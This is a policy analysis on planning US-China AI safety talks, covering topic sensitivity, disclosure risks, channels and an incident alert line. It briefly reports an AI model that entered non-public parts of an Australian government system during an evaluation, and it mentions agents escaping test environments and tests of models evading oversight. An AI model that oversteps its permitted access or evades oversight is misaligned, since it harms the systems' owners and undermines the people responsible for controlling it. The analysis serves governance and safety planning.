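A topic's political sensitivity can change within months. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. An American official would have found it awkward to propose safety talks with China soon afterward. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AI safety was "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda", according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. By early May the administration was considering a government review of new models before release, and in June it set up a voluntary review.

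The change has not been steady. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Eleven days later the White House announced the new dialogue with China. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November, the day of his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

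These statements leave room for talks about testing, warnings and incidents, but they make it hard for an American official to defend anything called regulation. According to Asia Society, critics see even the voluntary review as the start of a licensing system. The government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also become political. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

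Other topics have become more sensitive over the same period. Chinese access to Mythos was not a dispute before April, because nobody outside Anthropic knew what the model could do. By July it was not open to negotiation. One product release created the problem, and a Chinese model with similar abilities could make it much less important, since Chinese companies would no longer need American help to find the same flaws.

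Planners should answer the four questions when they draft the agenda and again in the week before the meeting. They should also revisit them after a new sanction or export rule, a public accusation against a named company, the release of a model that changes what people think AI can do, or a statement by either president. An item that has become too politically sensitive may need only a new title. For the mid-December summit in Miami, "comparing methods for testing advanced models" fits what Trump said in November, while "rules for testing advanced models" would give American officials a reason to reject a discussion they might otherwise accept.

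## Checking what a topic would reveal to the other side

Both governments could defend a session on "comparing methods for testing advanced models", but their delegates would still have to decide how much to say. An engineer who explains a method in too much detail may teach the other side how to build a stronger model, or reveal what their own country's models can already do. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for topics with little risk of either. They wrote about unofficial US-China talks, but expected many of their points to apply when some officials take part.

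### How an ordinary conversation can leak

Guest and Williams call the first harm proliferation, which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities have both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. For example, a model that writes excellent software may also be able to write software for a cyberattack.

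One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that earn higher ratings. If the raters mark down dangerous answers, the model gives fewer of them. But the same training makes the model better at doing whatever its owner wants. An American engineer who helps a Chinese developer correct a badly behaved model this way also gives the developer a more useful product, which an army could use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that raters can also reward Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

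Capability gains can also come later and unexpectedly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly to find out whether it is safe. RAND notes that their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips.

The second harm is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's AI systems are when its government doesn't want that known. Facts that a government chooses to publish to reassure a rival don't count. A participant may disclose a capability on purpose, believing that candor builds trust, or by accident, for example by describing which research areas a company is investing in.

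Listeners can also draw conclusions from what a speaker emphasizes. If the American delegates keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, the Chinese delegates may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have recently improved in biology, and they will report that conclusion.

Guest and Williams worry that a rival could use such information to prepare countermeasures, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is more certain about what it faces. They are less sure that disclosure would speed up a race to build advanced AI. In one of the two formal models they cite, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In the other, it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first. The risk to national security is therefore the stronger reason for caution.

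### Seven groups of lower-risk topics

Guest and Williams sort their suggestions into seven groups.

| Group | Example | Why the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from outside audits before a model's release | Participants can describe a practice without non-public details of the model |
| National regulation | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Comparing regulators requires no technical secrets |
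| International governance | "Red lines" that no developer should cross | Participants can discuss rules without describing unreleased systems |
| Non-proliferation measures | Norms for publishing risky research | Knowing a norm does not help anyone evade it |
| Details of safety risks | How an AI accident could become a catastrophe | Published research supplies enough material |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting when a model behaves abnormally | Some methods make a model safer without making it more useful |
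| Safety evaluations | How much access independent testers need | Rules for testers reveal little about how to produce a dangerous capability |

The first five groups are low risk for much the same reason: people can discuss them using public information. The risk therefore depends more on what participants say than on the topic. In a discussion of audits, for example, somebody might mention that a particular company has just begun testing for a particular danger, which suggests that its models may now pose it. A discussion of which risks regulators should tackle first can also lead someone to reveal what they have seen in an unreleased model.

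The non-proliferation group concerns keeping dangerous AI from third countries and the people in them. Even here, some details are unsafe to share. If a company explains exactly how it guards its model's trained parameters, the other side learns how to steal them. Guest and Williams think such talks would reduce proliferation overall, even if a little knowledge passed between the United States and China. They are unsure how far Beijing would cooperate, because its Global AI Governance Initiative holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

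For technical methods, they looked for research that does little to make a model more useful. Anomaly detection qualifies because it works as a safeguard, and its false alarms can slow a system down. Training a model to avoid acquiring money or influence may make it less capable. Their third example, multi-agent safety, aims to prevent harm when AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Kimmel's question about needing the other government also favors this topic, since the systems may belong to owners in both countries. But the case for its low risk has weakened since 2024, because developers now run agents in teams, and a method that stops agents from obstructing one another may also make the team more productive.

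Evaluations need the most care. To find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, testers try to draw out its strongest performance, so knowing how to test for a capability overlaps with knowing how to produce it. Guest and Williams would therefore discuss the governance of testing freely. They would share technical details only about tests of whether a model can evade human oversight, because a rival would find it hard to turn that ability against another country. They would not share technical details about tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

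This conflicts with Kimmel's recommendation to start with CBRN threats and with the chemical weapons item suggested earlier, in which each side would explain its tests. Delegates can follow both pieces of advice only if they explain what such a test should measure without disclosing its contents.

### Risks of joint technical research

Bucknall and colleagues asked a related question about research that scientists from rival countries might do together. They considered four risks:

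- The work could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, even if neither country gains on the other.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. Scientists who want to estimate how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a participant the opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

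They then rated four areas of research against each risk, in what they call a preliminary assessment.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
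| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols came out best because they record what both sides already know. They include a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about what to report and to whom, which make up most of what the incident channel still lacks. The main drawback is political, since countries and companies have sometimes used standards to advance their own interests.

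Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The two sides can limit the check to claims they have already shared. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector who enters a data center may still see how the owner protects it. A rival who helps build the checking tool could also rig it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

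They do not rule out evaluations or shared infrastructure, such as a common computing cluster for safety research. They compared only risks, so a high rating is a reason for precautions but does not settle whether the work is worth doing.

Both papers favor written practices based on common knowledge and consider detailed tests for weapons or cyberattacks risky. They differ on other tests. Guest and Williams see room for technical exchange on tests of whether a model evades oversight, while Bucknall and colleagues suggest less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. American and Chinese documents have since diverged on bias, so discussing it could now start a political argument, even though it would reveal few secrets.

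The two papers also cover different dangers. None of the four risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* corresponds exactly to unintended capabilities disclosure. The third comes closest, but it concerns technology other than AI. Guest and Williams do not cover sabotage, which is a greater danger in joint software than in conversation. For a meeting where people only talk, planners should begin with proliferation and disclosure, then add the other risks when someone proposes a joint tool or test.

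Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the papers were independent, because Saad Siddiqui, who co-wrote the later one, had also advised Guest and Williams on part of theirs. Both papers also rely on reasoning about what could leak, and neither checks its judgments against a record of what has leaked from past dialogues.

### Why nuclear locks were easier to share

People who favor sharing safety technology with a rival often cite permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Drawing on Ding's work, Bucknall and colleagues say the Soviet case succeeded because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about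 weapons.

Simplicity matters because it limits how much else the experts have to discuss. An engineer can explain the idea of a coded lock in an afternoon, but can't fully explain a lock that is part of a warhead's electronics without describing the warhead.

RAND also attributes part of the success with the Soviet Union to earlier contact between experts from the two countries. The lack of such contact hindered cooperation on the locks with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favor sharing. Competition has derailed official US-China work on nuclear security, but NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, has kept an unofficial dialogue going since 2018 and held the latest session near Beijing in July 2026.

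The comparison between bomb locks and AI safety techniques is weakest when it treats safety as separate from power. A lock does not make a bomb more destructive, but a technique that makes an AI model more reliable changes the model itself and may also change where people are willing to use it. RAND compares this to giving a driver better seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. A Chinese commander might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable model into a weapons system and cause a crisis.

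The nuclear case had this problem too. American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

RAND concludes that subjects such as risk management and incident reporting are safer to discuss than technical methods. The United States could also learn from discussing them. When RAND published the article in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design it.

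### Espionage and the value of what leaks

One problem Guest and Williams leave aside is espionage against participants. A scientist who attends a dialogue may become easier to spy on, and choosing the topic carefully doesn't prevent this. Hosts can ask everyone to leave work devices at home. They can also invite people who have no access to unreleased models, though those people know less about the newest dangers.

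The other problem is how to weigh the harm of a leak against the safety it brings. This is difficult for human feedback training because explaining it well could prevent an accident in China that harms other countries, but could also help China compete. Guest and Williams add that if a rival were likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use AI as a weapon, sharing even tests for offensive capabilities might improve national security. They do not estimate how likely that situation is.

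The damage from revealing something depends largely on how soon the other side would discover it anyway. Leaking something Chinese researchers would work out within weeks does little damage. China has skilled AI researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has been the largest foreign collaborator with American AI safety researchers since 2017. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably find most of the same techniques, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Anyone who accepts McGuire's estimate of an eight-month American lead has reason to be cautious about sharing a method that saves a Chinese developer three months.

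No formula settles such cases, but planners can often avoid the choice by asking whether the benefit depends on the sensitive detail.

### Splitting a topic into levels of detail

Most topics contain some facts that are safe to share and some that are not. Planners can separate them by dividing each topic into three parts: general principles, test procedures, and results and weaknesses. The table does this for the item suggested earlier about AI agents that accidentally break into outside computers during company tests.

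| Level | What the delegates would discuss | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Developers should isolate test environments and warn any outside organization that an agent reaches | Little beyond published advice |
| Test procedures | Who checks the environment before a test, what records the developer keeps, and who can stop the agent | How carefully developers work, and perhaps which dangers they expect |
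| Results and weaknesses | Which agents got out, how often and by what route, and which gaps remain open | How capable unreleased agents are, and which systems are easiest to attack |

Delegates can discuss the first level at almost any meeting. For the second, each side should prepare a text and have someone who knows its country's unreleased systems review it, because diplomats alone may not recognize a revealing detail. Delegates should not discuss the third level except for cases that a company or government has already published, which is why the item is a review of published cases.

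The chemical weapons item has the same three levels. The two sides could agree on the principle that a test should measure how much a model adds to what an untrained person could already do. They could also outline the procedure, including who runs the test and who decides what happens to a model that fails. The delegates should leave out the third level, which includes the test questions, the model's answers and any known ways around its safeguards.

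A low level of disclosure can limit what the talks achieve. Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of their discussions would be more productive if participants could cite non-public information, and two delegations that exchange only principles may learn nothing. The right level is the lowest one at which the talks can still achieve their purpose. The officials who operate the incident channel need a procedure, so an agreement that incidents matter is not enough. Only the third level helps the other side fix a flaw in software that both countries use.

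The limits on disclosure should be the same for every danger on the agenda. If American delegates describe their procedures for cyberattacks and loss of control but refuse to do so for biology, the refusal is itself a clue. Both sides can reduce such clues by working through a public list of risks in a fixed order. Guest and Williams also suggest a debriefing afterward, which could show whether participants came away overestimating the other side's abilities.

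### How the line moved on cryptography

Information that is safe to share now may be secret a few months later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described in detail two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic had shared the research with the US government and industry partners before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

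On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time they named no algorithm. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). People rely every day on the cryptography affected in December, whereas the July attacks threatened nobody's data.

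An American scientist at an unofficial dialogue in August could therefore have explained the attack on HAWK from a public web page. In December, the same scientist would have to stop at saying that weaknesses exist, that the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption do not share them, and that everyone should switch to such encryption sooner. These general statements are still useful because Chinese banks and ministries can act on them without learning how the attacks work.

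The companies revealed a capability deliberately in the announcement, after consulting the government about what to disclose and when. But readers can infer more from the companies' behavior. Both have moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Guest and Williams had warned that observers can tell from a sudden increase in precautions that a developer's systems have become more dangerous.

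On 2 December three American federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief reported. A Chinese delegate would also naturally ask which description is right. An American who used inside knowledge to reconcile them could easily reveal too much, so the delegation needs a prepared answer.

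Details that are unsafe to share now may become safe later. Details about encryption weaknesses will be much less dangerous once most organizations have changed their encryption, and a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses before then. Planners should therefore date each judgment about what is safe to say and review it whenever they reassess political sensitivity. If cryptography comes up in Miami in mid-December, the two sides could safely compare how they persuade companies to change their encryption, but they should not exchange lists of the systems that have yet to change.

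## Checking that a working channel exists

Once delegates know what they can safely say about a topic, they need someone on the other side who can act on it. A channel is the body, people and procedure through which the two sides discuss a topic and follow it up. A workable channel passes five tests:

- Each government has a body responsible for the topic.
- The people each side sends have matching expertise.
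- They have the authority to follow up after the meeting.
- Both sides use the procedure in practice.
- Contact can survive a political crisis.

Organizers can check responsibility, expertise and authority before a meeting by comparing the two lists of delegates. It is harder to predict whether both sides will use a channel and keep it open in a crisis, and the best evidence is how earlier US-China channels performed. The answers also depend on the topic. For example, finance officials may be able to schedule talks on testing AI models but not be the right people to hold them.

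### Why the Geneva talks went wrong

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Geneva meeting of May 2024 a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center, a State Department official. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved from AI risks toward politics and trade. McGuire describes the two delegations similarly.

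Ryan Hass blames poor preparation instead. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve.

Both explanations may be right, since a disagreement about the agenda can lead one side to send the wrong people. If Chinese officials expected to discuss global rules and export controls, diplomats were a sensible choice. All three accounts are American, and there is no known public Chinese explanation of how Beijing chose its team, so it is unclear which problem came first.

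Better staffing alone might not have helped, because Chinese engineers instructed to complain about chip controls would still have done so. The two sides should therefore agree on the agenda before exchanging lists of delegates, and each list should include at least one senior official and one specialist for every item. This combines Hass's advice to do the diplomatic groundwork with MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to pair senior officials with technical experts.

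Senior delegates cannot replace specialists. In July 2026 there was a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Triolo responded that such political authority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise into the room".

Stanciuc reported that He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang met Bessent and Greer in New York that September. These delegations were much better matched than the two in Geneva, but all four officials handle finance or trade. Working-level teams continued the talks the next day, and AI specialists may have taken part, though neither government has named any.

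Authority is a separate problem, especially on the Chinese side. Kyle Chan said at the October discussion at Brookings that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily. Without that signal, a Chinese expert may have to refer even simple questions to a superior. One check is to ask what each delegate could do the next morning without further permission, such as sending a document or calling a counterpart.

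### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had crisis lines for almost three decades. In April 1998 they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, and in February 2008 they agreed to set one up between their defense departments, according to War on the Rocks.

China has repeatedly failed to answer calls from Washington during crises. It did not answer after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the defense line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could also go unanswered in a politically sensitive incident.

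China seems to have chosen not to talk, and the equipment was probably not to blame. Perhaps officers could not say anything until their leaders had settled on a position, a problem that a faster or more secure line would not solve.

China has also stopped scheduled talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended several talks on military issues, law enforcement and climate change. Climate policy had nothing to do with the visit, so keeping AI talks technical would not protect them from a crisis over Taiwan.

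Some channels resume after being cut off. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue based partly on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a practical or strategic benefit. China canceled the maritime talks, among others, in August 2022, and they resumed in April 2024. This gives some reason to hope that AI talks would restart after a crisis, but not that they would continue during one.

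A twenty-month gap might be tolerable for an exchange on testing methods, since engineers could pick up where they left off. It would defeat the purpose of an incident line, which matters most when relations are bad. The two governments could agree in writing to keep the line open if they suspend other talks, and send routine test messages to make answering a habit. Neither measure can force a government to answer. But if the line has been active every week, the sender would at least know that the message had arrived and that silence was deliberate.

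### Which bodies could talk to each other

The table pairs existing bodies that could form a channel. These pairings are illustrative, and the two governments have not announced them as an official division of work.

| American side | Chinese side | Suitable AI subjects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and the trade representative | He Lifeng's team and the commerce ministry | Scope and schedule of the dialogue; terms of the incident channel | No publicly named AI specialists |
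| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | TC260, CAICT, or the China AI Safety and Development Association | Testing methods; technical definitions | No single Chinese counterpart |
| State Department | Foreign ministry | Joint statements; wording in both languages | Limited technical expertise |
| Defense Department | Defense ministry | Human control of weapons; accidents with military AI | Contact often stops in a crisis |
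| Justice Department and FBI | Ministry of Public Security | AI-enabled fraud and hacking by criminals | Mutual accusations of state hacking |

The Treasury-led mechanism does best on authority and regular use. Bessent and He have met regularly for about a year and a half to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, according to Transport Topics (2026). In a call on 30 July 2026, He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, but the two sides agreed to communicate more and met in New York within two months.

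The mechanism also withstood a smaller test in November. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue. The presidents met anyway, but the restrictions may be one reason there has been no public report of a separate round on AI that month.

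The mechanism still depends heavily on Bessent and He. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). For AI, that would require each side to have a permanent staff contact who stays in place if Bessent or He changes jobs.

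Technical bodies are better suited to discussing how to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, works with American developers to test advanced models. China spreads similar work across several organizations, including TC260, which writes standards, and CAICT, which tests AI systems. Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to represent them in international discussions of AI safety. An American engineer might need to talk to CAICT to compare test procedures and to TC260 to agree on what "loss of control" means.

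These bodies have had few chances to get to know each other. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, brought together government testing offices from many countries but left out China, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out.

Each side also has a reason to distrust the other's technical body. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports to China. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which polices what Chinese people can read online. A short list of permitted subjects, approved by both governments, would reassure engineers on both sides that talking about tests is not meant to gather evidence for sanctions or spread censorship.

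No channel is clearly responsible for the military understanding that Bessent announced in November. He said the presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A Treasury secretary can't give orders to the armed forces or explain what counts as "major". The defense departments are the natural channel for those questions. According to ABC News, the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. China's one-page statement gave few details, so it is unclear whether the memorandum will cover AI.

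Police may be the most overlooked channel for discussing criminal misuse of AI. At the Shenzhen meeting, according to Xinhua, Xi said cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. The officers who work on those cases could also take up scams that use AI-generated voices, without waiting for a new dialogue. But they would be a poor choice for discussing hackers whom either government suspects of working for the other.

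### Matching topics to tracks

Siddiqui and colleagues addressed their recommendations to governments, standards bodies, industry groups and Track II dialogues. Governments would handle dangerous capabilities and proliferation, while the technical standards the study recommends would suit bodies such as NIST and TC260.

This division makes sense because only governments can promise to warn each other or restrict their own armed forces. Standards bodies can agree on how to measure a fault without deciding which products to ban, and they already employ people to write definitions.

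Companies know how they run tests and what went wrong in them. The American side had planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, could host the exchange with China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance as its partner. Companies would need their governments to assure them that the exchange is legal, and they may still not want to describe their failures to competitors.

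R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, gives one reason official meetings rarely close the "expertise-authority gap" that Xiao describes. In diplomatic language, "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, which governments built themselves.

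Track II suits topics on which governments have no position yet, or one they are not ready to defend. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has worked this way for seven years. Edelman says participants explore ways the two countries' policies could overlap, and governments can deny any connection with the outcome. Officials have little time for "100-hour dialogues" or long studies of every question, but they can pick up the ideas they like from these talks and ignore the rest.

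AI-enabled biological terrorism could be a topic for unofficial talks first. Edelman has heard Chinese participants and others express concern about it, but doubts whether Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. An unofficial group could work out which parts officials could discuss without revealing dangerous details.

Hass warns that progress in the dialogue has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. A funder who judged the dialogue by a single meeting might have ended it too early. But Hass and Edelman both take part in the dialogue and have an interest in its reputation. Its influence on either government is also hard to measure.

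For Track II, the test is whether participants can get a good idea to officials who could use it, rather than whether they have authority themselves. Kimmel suggests that governments stay less involved in these dialogues. He cites Concordia AI's count of 12 between China and the West, so organizers should check whether an existing group already covers a topic before starting another.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, offer advice on running unofficial meetings, mainly for technical experts who discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. Several of their recommendations help with choosing and testing a channel:

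- Invite people who want to solve the problem and will follow the rules of the meeting.
- Make sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have over their own institutions.
- Keep confidential who said what, and consider publishing a summary of the discussion.
- Split into smaller groups when the main one is deadlocked.
- Keep some of the same people from one meeting to the next, but bring in new ones too.

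The advice about influence prevents a common disappointment. A Chinese professor may sincerely support stricter tests while the professor's university works on a project that ignores them. An American who expected the professor to change university policy could conclude that the professor was lying. Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American participants, which could limit what they say but may help their ideas reach officials.

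Participants from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China, and Singapore or Switzerland can offer relatively neutral ground. Including other countries seems useful for a dialogue on accidents that could affect everyone. It is less suitable for a review of how US-China hotlines failed, since neither country may want to discuss that in front of others.

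Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages participants to think about winning a competition. But the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has lasted with national security as its main subject, probably because of who attends. Former officials are used to discussing military risks with a rival, while machine learning researchers may have little to say about them and more to lose if their governments object. A topic may therefore fail in one Track II group and do well in another.

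### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the clearest current example of a topic with political approval but no known working procedure. In New York in September, Bessent presented the American proposal for a national security incident alert system as a line of communication. He said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Stanciuc reported. Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad" but did not say whether China accepted the proposal.

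Both governments announced the alert channel within a week, but it still has no public definition of an incident, and China has not said whether it accepts the American standard of a national security event. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. A week later, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, what either side must report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's report on the presidents' meeting on 19 November nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions the channel.

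According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cites the example of Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

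This might happen if an American AI model accidentally entered a Chinese health ministry's computers. A similar accident happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed.

OpenAI would learn of the accident first, unless the ministry noticed it. The US government can't send a warning until the company tells it, so the procedure has to begin with a rule requiring companies to report such accidents to the government. American officials would then have to decide whether the accident is serious enough to report to China. They might decide it isn't, because nobody lost any data, but Chinese officials who found an American AI agent inside a ministry would be much more likely to suspect espionage.

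A threshold based only on damage would miss this case. The two sides could add a second rule that each must tell the other when it learns that one of its companies' AI agents has entered the other's government systems or critical infrastructure, regardless of the damage. This would produce more warnings, some about trivial events, but they would include the cases most likely to look like attacks.

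The warning would also need to reach someone who can contact the ministry's network staff at night. A finance official in Beijing could receive it but probably couldn't find the affected computer or tell whether the model was still active. The table gives a possible starting point for each of the three gaps.

| Gap | Known public position | Illustrative starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | None | A technical duty officer and a diplomat on each side, available at all hours |
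| Threshold | "Serious" incidents | Serious harm, or entry by an AI agent into the other side's government or critical systems |
| Response | None | Confirm receipt within an hour, name a technical contact, and send an update within a day |

The American side could keep the first message short, identifying the affected system, the time of the event and a person to call, and saying whether the model has stopped and whether the entry was accidental. The Chinese side might reasonably doubt a claim that it was accidental. Chinese staff would not have to rely entirely on trust if the American side also sent technical details they could compare with their own computer records. Both sides would have to agree beforehand which details are safe to send.

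Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. That fits an accident at a company, but not an attack by criminals who have downloaded an open-weight model. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know. The Americans would have the information to send, and a request for help would be more useful than a warning. The procedure therefore needs to handle both warnings and requests for help, unless the governments send criminal cases through the police.

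Another option is to use the existing hotlines. Lawfare published a proposal for either a separate AI hotline, covering civilian and military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. Using those lines would take less work than setting up a new one. But according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the defense line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the staff lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. An AI agent could spread through many computers in those 48 hours.

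A separate technical line makes more sense for civilian accidents, which are likely to be more frequent and less politically sensitive than military ones. The military lines should still be available for AI incidents, because an officer who sees a drone behave strangely will call another officer before the Treasury. The two governments need to agree which line to use first, or each may wait for a message on a different one.

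As far as the public knows, the new line has never been used in a crisis, so an exercise is the closest substitute. The two sides could send a report of an invented incident through the channel and time each step. This could reveal delays before a real crisis, such as a Chinese duty officer needing six hours to get permission to reply.

### When a topic has no channel

A missing channel is a poor reason to drop an important topic. Governments seldom assign staff to a subject before they have agreed to discuss it, so requiring an existing channel would exclude almost every new danger. It would have excluded AI incidents in the summer of 2026, because the two countries had no dedicated line for them.

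If no working channel exists, setting one up can be the first topic. For example, an item on AI-enabled biological risks could begin with each side naming a responsible office and a technical contact. This reveals very little and doesn't require the two countries to agree about the danger. A Lawfare article also predicted that an AI hotline would encourage the two countries to use hotlines more generally.

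Godek and Elmgren want the United States and China to set up communication on AI before they need it in a crisis. The US-Soviet hotline is a precedent for building a line before the next crisis. The two countries agreed on it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow diplomatic messages were. The Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams.

Governments can use a new channel to avoid the subject it was meant to address. Kimmel points out that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or adding an achievement to an otherwise quarrelsome summit. A channel suits this purpose because leaders can announce one in a sentence and leave it unstaffed. The agenda item should therefore include a date for the first exchange between the named contacts. If they exchange no message by then, a Track II group can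 continue with the topic while officials use their next meeting for something else.

The right response also depends on which test a channel fails. A government can name an office or add a specialist to its delegation within weeks. If delegates lack authority, only their superiors can grant it, so the request belongs in the preparations for a leaders' meeting. A record of unanswered calls is harder to repair, and the best response may be to keep several channels open, including unofficial ones.

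A weak channel is also more acceptable for some topics than others. An incident warning that reaches the wrong office is better than no warning if someone there passes it on. A poorly staffed session on military AI could do damage if it turned into an argument like the one in Geneva and the two sides canceled the next round.

Trump's and Xi's governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what China calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua. If that plan includes AI, it could assign some of this work by naming the office responsible for each topic and the person who will answer the incident line.

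## Deciding what talks on a topic should produce

Two delegations could use the same channel to swap published test methods or to negotiate a limit that inspectors enforce. These results need very different amounts of trust, so a topic may be ready for one but years away from the other. Planners should choose the result before the meeting, because it affects whom each side sends and what it prepares.

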